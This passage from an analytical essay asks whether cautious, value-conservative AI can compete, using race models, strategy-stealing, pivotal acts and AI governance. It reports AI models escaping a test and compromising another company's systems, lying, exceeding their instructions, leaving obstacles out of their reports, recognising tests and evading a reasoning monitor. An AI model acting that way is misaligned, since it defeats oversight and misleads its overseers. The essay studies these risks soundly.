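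The stakes are also much higher. Someone who can't get a joke from an assistant may not bother to open another account. A woman whose father is forgetting her name would put up with a higher price, a worse interface and an unfamiliar company. The modest penalties in Kireyev's data are therefore poor evidence that few people would leave over something they badly wanted. On the other hand, some families might be more cautious about a drug that permanently changes someone's temperament, and would choose a company because they trusted it. Zou found that users who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness put Claude first 59% of the time, yet about eight times as many people used ChatGPT as their main assistant. Trust alone evidently doesn't decide which assistant people use most.

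Consumers might also have little say in which superintelligence prevails. A government could adopt one for a whole country, and a system that made money by trading shares or designing machines wouldn't need to be popular with consumers. We can't infer from these surveys what happens when developers or states compete for power.

Even where users do decide, the number who would have to leave for the AI's caution to fail depends on what it is trying to prevent. If a small share of patients got the dementia cure elsewhere, society's character would hardly change. But if the AI were withholding instructions for making a deadly virus, one user who got them from a more permissive system could be enough.

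## Would less cautious systems outcompete cautious ones?

A value-conservative AI could satisfy every patient who used it and still be outcompeted. A developer with a less cautious AI might use it to design better chips, trade shares or fight a war, even if no one preferred its chatbot. The competitiveness objection is therefore also about competition between developers, companies and governments.

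### What caution costs

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up, in money, time or performance, to have an AI that does what people intend. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term for safety testing that slows a developer's progress.

OpenAI gave unusually concrete figures in August 2026, after its models broke out of an isolated test and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company also estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. At that rate, a fixed budget covers about 83% as much work.

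A rich developer can pay costs like these. But value conservatism also rules out some actions altogether, and money can't remove that disadvantage. For example, an AI that won't release the dementia cure until a public body has decided will have to wait for the decision even if its budget doubles.

Slower growth also reduces a developer's share of resources more in the long run than a large one-time expense. Suppose two developers start with equal resources. If one spends a fifth of its resources on safety and both then grow at the same rate, it keeps about 44% of the combined total. If caution instead lowers its growth to 8% a year while the other grows at 10%, its share falls to 29% after fifty years and 14% after a hundred.

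### A race between developers

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each developer in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

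A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The losers get 1 − e from a rival's success, where e is the enmity between developers. Developers don't mind who wins when e is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two developers have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and their enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. The rival could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.3, which would give the rival slightly less than a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If the rival lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of a success worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. But if the leader were any more careful, the rival would cut its own precautions and win, so the leader stops at 0.6.

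In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, the leader in this example would choose a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70%.

Developers may also know less than this. If each one's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

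| Developers | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more rivals and more enmity both raise the risk, and the risk is lowest when developers don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. Developers who know they are weak take large risks, and so does a leader who knows that a rival is close behind. The risk is much lower when skill matters more than corner-cutting. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 4, the risks for two developers with an enmity of 1 are 0%, 8% and 23%. Developers could also reduce enmity by agreeing in advance to share any enormous profits, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies using the same model.

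Value conservatism may be even harder to sustain in a race than ordinary safety. A reckless developer would also suffer in a disaster, so it has some reason to be careful. But a developer that thinks the dementia cure is wonderful doesn't see releasing it as a risk.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a unilateralist's curse in AI development, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on human-level AI in 37 countries. If 72 developers each had an independent 95% chance of holding back a disputed cure, the chance that all of them would hold it back is only about 2.5%.

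### Is it really a race?

The model assumes a single finish line. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports the objection that no one could ever say they had won, because AI will keep improving. The survey replies that this underestimates how much power human-level AI or superintelligence could give whoever has it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that decide at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, instead of choosing a safety level once. When the danger is moderate, two outcomes are stable: both firms race, or both hold back to let safety research keep up. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient firms all favor holding back. But even very fast safety research doesn't remove the racing outcome, so firms could still race because each expects the other to.

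Slowing down also benefits the developer that does it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their models twice as quickly, each model has half as long to help with safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a developer that uses half of its computing power for capability and 5% for safety, and gets through the dangerous period in 18 months at full speed. A slower developer knows more about safety at each stage, but it also has dangerous models in use for more months.

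### Can a cautious AI copy its rivals?

Even if several superintelligences coexist, the cautious ones could gradually lose influence. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason for hope. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could "steal", or copy, by using an analogous strategy that gains them about as much influence. Under this assumption, people who start with 90% of the world's computing power and have AIs that serve them well should be able to keep roughly 90% of the influence.

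This seems to suit value conservatism quite well. Christiano is interested in flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which is useful whatever people later decide to do with it. An AI could gather it now and leave unsettled value questions for later.

In the comments, Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, objected that an AI that defers to its users will respect their mistakes, while an unaligned rival can exploit them. Christiano replied that he meant an AI that gathers influence its users can control, guided by what they would prefer on reflection. Wei Dai suspected that he was using narrow preferences to argue that the AI is safe and much broader ones to argue that it is competitive. Christiano didn't think this hid an important problem. But it is a problem for a value-conservative AI, because if the AI works out what people would want on reflection and acts on the result,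 it may have answered the unsettled questions for them.

The assumption fails when a rival's strategy depends on disputed methods. Suppose a rival gains influence by making better batteries, selling the dementia cure, and running millions of digital workers that may be conscious. A value-conservative AI can copy the batteries, but it would have to ask before selling the cure or running the workers. If these two businesses raise the rival's growth from 8% a year to 10%, the cautious AI's share will shrink as in the earlier example. Its owners could let it do both, but fear of losing market share is a bad reason to conclude that digital workers don't suffer.

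Copying a rival can also fail when the rival minds disaster less. Suppose either side can start a conflict that gives it a 50% chance of victory and a 50% chance of ruining everyone. The cautious side values its own victory at 10, the rival's victory at 6 and ruin at 0. Fighting is worth 5 to it on average and conceding is worth 6, so it would rather concede. The rival values its own victory at 10 and everything else at 0. Fighting is also worth 5 to the rival, but conceding is worth 0, so it would rather fight. The cautious side could build the same weapons, but its threat to use them would be much less believable.

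### Does selection favor fewer constraints?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition will also determine what kinds of AI survive. In his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argues that natural selection can happen outside biology, wherever there is variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how successfully the variants spread. Developers build many AIs, base new ones on old ones, and make more copies of the ones that do well. An AI that will deceive or break rules has more ways to do well, so Hendrycks expects such traits to spread.

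Critics can reply that which AIs spread depends on who selects them. People bred wolves into dogs by keeping the ones that obeyed, and developers can likewise discard an AI that lies to them. Constraints can also be an advantage, as they are for a bank whose customers trust it not to gamble with their savings. Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable either. He suggests designing AIs' motivations carefully, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

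His argument seems most worrying where nobody can discard a deceptive AI. A company can drop one from its own products, but not one that belongs to a competitor or a foreign army.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's recent models are a test of whether a developer will reject an AI for having too few constraints. The company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*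 (Ray, 2026).

OpenAI rejected the model partly because it didn't ask when it should have. It presumably failed to ask during ordinary tasks rather than over unsettled value questions, but a value-conservative AI would need the same habit of asking.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, the model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points at less than a third of the running cost, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at a twentieth of the cost. So OpenAI's customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a better model, and the company still led a major rival on this test. It is unclear how much business OpenAI lost in the meantime, or how good GPT-6.1 Astra would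 have been.

It is also unclear how much the delay improved safety. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report on the new models. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. This complicates the comparison with dogs, because a developer that discards every model that misbehaves in tests may end up either with obedient models or with models that behave well only in tests.

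In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Developers in the race model behave in much the same way. The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay of a few weeks despite competition, but it is weak evidence that one would accept a delay of five years.

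### Cheap models and fast progress

The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese AI models whose weights anyone can download. The companies like the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later could take years.

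This shows that companies will switch to save money, so a developer could lose customers if an alignment tax raised its prices. It doesn't show that companies prefer less cautious AI. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused even more harmless requests than the American models in RefusalBench. But a company that downloads a model can retrain it to refuse less, so any caution the developer builds in may last only as long as the company wants it. Nobody seems to have measured how often companies do this.

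Anthropic is a more encouraging example. It lost a Pentagon contract rather than loosen its safeguards, but it doesn't seem to have fallen behind. After studying the company for 11 weeks, the evaluation group METR estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says Anthropic's revenue is growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI.

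Anthropic might have grown even faster with fewer safeguards, and no study can compare it with a less cautious version of itself. Its caution may also have lagged behind its models' capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic's speed is weaker evidence that caution slows a company only slightly.

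The faster AI progresses, the more progress each delay gives up. If AI improves twice as fast, a two-week pause gives up as much progress as a four-week pause used to. Anthropic seems well aware of the competition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

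### What could remove the disadvantage?

A rule that binds everyone could help cautious developers a great deal. In the earlier example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the leader had to keep its safety level down to 0.3 to win. If a law set a minimum safety level of 0.6 for both, the rival could not score above −0.1, so the leader could raise its safety level to 0.9 and still win. The chance of disaster would fall from 70% to about 10%.

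If the law binds only the leader, the leader has to choose a safety level of at least 0.6. Its score is then at most 0.2, and the rival wins with a safety level just below 0.3. The chance of disaster is still about 70%, but the rival would now be the one to cause it.

Existing laws are much weaker than the minimum in this example. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act covers developers with revenue above $500 million and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

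These laws mainly require developers to disclose their precautions, so a developer with a stricter policy still bears most of the extra burden alone. OpenAI (2026) says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. Neither law specifies how developers should handle unsettled value questions.

Some developers want stronger shared rules. In September 2026, Altman backed Amodei's call to pace AI development and said the shift toward safety would have downsides but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*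 (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold.

OpenAI also decided to publish a measure of its models' progress, so that developers can agree when a model has reached a limit. In the race model, knowing how close rivals are can increase the danger. Publishing progress is therefore safest when combined with a binding rule, which rivals in other countries would also have to accept.

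Liability is another way to make recklessness expensive. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $20 million of expected harm, so a developer that would have to pay for the accident should take the precaution. But liability won't deter a developer from risking a harm too large for it to pay, or one that leaves nobody to sue. It also works poorly for unsettled value questions. A court can award damages for poisoning a patient, but it would struggle to decide whether making a society more trusting counts as an injury. Liability could also penalize caution if families sued a developer for withholding a cure.

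A developer with a large enough lead doesn't need any of this. In the race model, a lead as large as the enmity lets it be completely safe. But real leads are temporary. A developer that is six months ahead can give people only six months, not five years, to debate the dementia cure before a rival can release one. If it used that time to become even stronger, it would be racing too.

Some customers will pay for caution that protects them. Companies don't want an agent that lies about its work or uses accounts without permission, so OpenAI had commercial as well as ethical reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A hospital would likewise pay more for an AI that never makes up a dose, but it has much less reason to pay for one that withholds a cure to protect its patients' neighbors.

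## Could a value-conservative AI help prevent unsafe AI?

Suppose a value-conservative AI runs a hospital perfectly for two years. It cures infections, asks before changing anyone's temperament, and withholds a dementia cure while the public debates it. If a developer on another continent then releases an AI that kills everyone, the hospital AI's caution will not have protected its patients.

The competitiveness objection is hardest to answer when it concerns unsafe AI, because it requires only that somebody build a dangerous system. A cautious AI could answer the objection by helping to prevent that, but it isn't obvious that it could do so and remain cautious.

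### A safe machine with no evident use

Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* describes an AI that only proves theorems. People give it a statement in formal logic, and it tries to write a proof. A simple program checks the proof, reports 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then discards it. The AI runs in a shielded box, without exact details of how the checker works. People learn only whether the AI proved a statement they chose, so it has very little opportunity to manipulate them.

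This theorem-proving machine has no evident use in preventing unsafe AI. Arbital points out that nobody has a plan that would save the world if people knew which theorems were provable. Telling everyone to build only theorem-proving machines wouldn't work either, because humanity can't coordinate well enough to develop a single kind of AI forever.

Arbital describes the problem of relevant limited AI as finding a task that an AI could do under limits that make it much safer, and that would still help enough to prevent catastrophe. For example, the task might have a goal that is very easy to specify, or leave the AI so few options that people could foresee them all. In a 2021 discussion of the problem with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that if an AI that only proved theorems could save the world, building one would immediately become the obvious line of research.

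### What counts as a pivotal act?

A pivotal act is a single action that greatly and lastingly reduces the danger from unsafe AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act* requires the action to make a large positive difference a billion years later.

The standard is strict because people can connect almost anything to AI safety. Someone who studies unemployment among truck drivers could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. This may all be true, but truck drivers' jobs are one of many things that affect relations between countries.

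Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a catastrophe, and the dealing continues until an ace appears. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and dealing the cards 1% more slowly would be neither.

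By this standard, the dementia cure wouldn't be pivotal, and neither would curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. AI helped to prove the conjecture in November 2026, and the world is in as much danger from unsafe AI as it was before, as Arbital expected.

One of Arbital's positive examples is an AI that copies the minds of fifty researchers onto computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Two months would give them more than 1,600 years to work out how to make AI safe, though they might still fail.

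### Can a weak act be enough?

Yudkowsky thinks that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to suffice. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Soon after one developer can build an AI that could destroy the world, many others will be able to. He gives it between three months and two years, if things go well.
2. Somebody therefore has to use AI to prevent the disaster within that time.
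3. If people could prevent it without a very powerful AI, they could do so today, and apparently they can't.
4. An AI powerful enough to prevent it is powerful enough to be dangerous.

His usual illustration, which he also gave to Ngo, is an AI that builds swarms of microscopic machines to melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would need, not as a proposal, and says the act he has in mind would be just as politically unacceptable.

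Step 3 seems too quick. Some work is within human ability but far too slow or expensive for people to do on the necessary scale. A million copies of an AI no smarter than a good engineer could do it. People could also stop developing dangerous AI already if enough governments agreed to, and it isn't clear that a more powerful AI is the best way to get that agreement.

Still, the argument is a serious problem for value conservatism if it is even roughly right. Strong acts override other people's choices, and whether anyone may do that is about as unsettled as value questions get. The candidates on Arbital's own list all raise questions of this kind:

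| Candidate | Some unsettled value questions |
|---|---|
| Copying researchers' minds and speeding them up | Are the copies people? May anyone switch them off when the work is done? |
| Making some humans far more intelligent than anyone alive | Who should be enhanced, and what would they owe everyone else? |
| Preventing every hostile superintelligence | Who may override other countries' decisions, and how much damage is acceptable? |
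| A world government that monitors dangerous technology (a borderline case) | How much power should one government have? |

A strict value-conservative AI would decline all four, but one that weighed the dangers of abstaining might agree to at least one. If it were sure that everyone would die unless it melted the GPUs, it might see the situation as the same kind of emergency as the poisoned water.

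But the man with the poison is a particular person with a plan for tonight, whereas a forecast that some unknown developer will destroy the world next year could easily be wrong. An AI willing to seize control because of such a forecast would itself be one of the dangers people want to prevent. A value-conservative AI should show the forecast to governments and let them decide what to do.

### The trouble with planning one

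Even planning a pivotal act can do harm. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) accepts Yudkowsky's point that nothing weak enough to be safe could prevent unsafe AI on its own, and concludes that no single developer should try. If a company intends to destroy its rivals' chips, the rivals will be frightened and hurry to build powerful AI first. The company would also have to hire people willing to break into other firms and violate national borders. Its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether one of them would leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

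Critch would rather have many states and companies each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can send out an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers that appear to be running a rogue AI. One country might design the devices, and others would install them on their own territory.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter noted that a false alarm might mean firing a weapon into China or Russia.

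These are good questions, but they apply only to the pulse devices. Hardly anyone would object to the other half of the immune system, a more secure internet. The pulse devices are coercive whether one company or fifty governments build them, although a government at least has some authority over computers in its own country.

In the discussion of *Pivotal act intentions*, an earlier post by Critch, John Wentworth objected that Critch hadn't shown that acting alone is harder than getting all the major governments to carry out an effective plan together. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act without counting the fear and panic that intending it would cause beforehand. Both have a point, because planning to act alone could make the race more dangerous without making an agreement between governments easier to reach.

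### Many small contributions

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. In his view, safe AIs can reduce the danger in several ways, none of which has to be decisive. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unsafe AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy" that an unsafe AI could otherwise use to grow explosively. Examples of free energy include unpatched security flaws and easy profits that no trader has noticed yet.

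He also doubts the alternative is realistic. A developer with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could use the same power to impose a new world order. Existing states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence, and he expects them to respond strongly. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith similarly describes a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which very many people and AIs each make a modest improvement.

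Modest improvements can add up only if they keep coming. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody builds an AI that destroys the world. Over fifty years, the chance of disaster is more than 99%. If a burst of safety work cuts the annual risk to 5% and then stops, the chance is still about 92%. But if safety work halves the risk every year, the chance that the disaster ever happens is about 19%.

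Yudkowsky is right that a single modest improvement in safety mostly delays the danger. Christiano and Carlsmith can reply that the improvements don't have to stop, because each generation of safe AI can help make the next one safe. But AI also speeds up work on more powerful AI. For the annual risk to keep falling, safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, or people have to slow that growth.

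### What could a value-conservative AI contribute?

Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that the pivotal act could be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than building microscopic machines, because the AI would have to write code for other AIs and understand human psychology in great detail. Christiano expects AI to greatly accelerate alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and notes that checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it. His view is partly supported by METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, since AI has not overpowered humans. But METR was measuring progress in the models' abilities, so its finding is also evidence that the danger is growing faster.

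Much AI safety research raises no unsettled value questions. Finding a better way to tell when another AI is lying, for example, is uncontroversial. But a value-conservative AI would have to consult people about whose instructions a superintelligence should follow when its users disagree.

**Software verification.** An AI can prove mathematically that a program will never do certain things, such as overwrite memory that belongs to another program. Carlsmith thinks that if AIs could verify enough code, they might radically improve the world's computer security, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself or steal computing power. Even an AI that only proves theorems could help with this, since "this program cannot crash" can be a theorem.

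Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes fixing bugs first. By comparison, people needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of one operating system. Verification is an example of work that people could always do in principle but rarely had the time for. The guarantees are narrow, though. Some of the proofs cover only test programs on one kind of chip, with inputs up to a set size. Even perfect software wouldn't stop a developer from training a dangerous AI on its own computers.

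Verification is probably the least disputed item on this list, but it is still somewhat disputed. Police sometimes use a security flaw to get into a kidnapper's phone, and people disagree about whether they should be able to.

Training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of chips from a very specialized supply chain. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith sees this as a source of leverage. An AI could help detect dangerous training by looking for suspicious activity in data centers or helping design chips that report how their owners use them.

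False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose inspectors monitor 100,000 large computing jobs a year, ten of which are dangerous. If a detector catches 99% of the dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones. A value-conservative AI could report every alarm to human inspectors. If it controlled Critch's pulse devices and fired at every alarm, it would destroy about a hundred harmless projects for each dangerous one. People would also have to decide how much privacy to give up and how risky a training run must be before anyone may stop it.

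**Verifying treaties.** Here a cautious AI could make a large difference without forcing anyone to do anything. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. There is a 50% risk of extinction if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Suppose you value a world led by your country at 10, a world led by the rival at 4, a shared world at 7 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values are then:

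| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| You rush | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Your best choice is to match the rival, whether it goes slowly or rushes. With these numbers, going slowly is better if you are at least 57% confident that the rival will too. An AI inspector that raised your confidence from 50% to 90% would therefore change your best choice from rushing to going slowly, without changing what you want. It could also protect each side's secrets by reading all of a data center's records and reporting only whether the training stayed within the agreed limit, much as the theorem machine outputs only a 1 or a 0.

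The treaty would set the limit, so the inspector wouldn't have to choose it. The countries would still have to agree on what to do about a violation. Carlsmith also warns that a country whose leaders don't believe in the danger may rush ahead no matter what its rival does.

**Advising governments.** A value-conservative AI could help advise government leaders by forecasting risks and running demonstrations that skeptics can check for themselves. It could also look for deals that both sides prefer. But forecasts can't determine how much extra risk of extinction a government should accept to cure diseases five years sooner. The AI would also have to word that question fairly.

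### Could governments decide the rest?

In each of these cases, the AI can do much of the work, but someone else has to set and enforce the limits. Governments are the obvious candidates, since they already do something similar for chemical weapons and nuclear material. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

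In September 2026 there was little coordination between the United States and China on AI. After the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the two countries to work together to slow AI down, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" on the same day, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). But Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials from the two countries were already holding their first talks on AI.

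Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed on a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could be valuable if a rogue AI attacked both countries and each suspected the other. But the agreement commits them only to talk and sets no limits. Analysts told ABC News that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon because both countries see AI as central to their economic and military competition (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

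The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, just after the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. They agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". That would rule out an AI that melted the world's chips on its own initiative, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

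Other initiatives propose more but bind even fewer of the major developers. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, but they don't have to comply.

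The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much stricter. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, and Congress hasn't passed it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) explains that the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. An American law couldn't by itself stop a developer in China. The act would also ban a value-conservative superintelligence, so any help with verification or treaties would have to come from weaker systems. Those might be enough, since Claude verified 123 libraries without being superintelligent.

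None of these measures yet requires a developer to stop training a dangerous model. Governments could still handle the disputed part if they have a decade to build on what they have started. If they have only the three months to two years that Yudkowsky expects, the recent pace isn't encouraging. Two months after the United States and China agreed to talk, they had guardrails that nobody has defined.

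Even a treaty that worked perfectly would answer only part of the competitiveness objection. If a rival used a safe, obedient AI to sell the dementia cure after the treaty came into force, the inspectors would have no reason to intervene.
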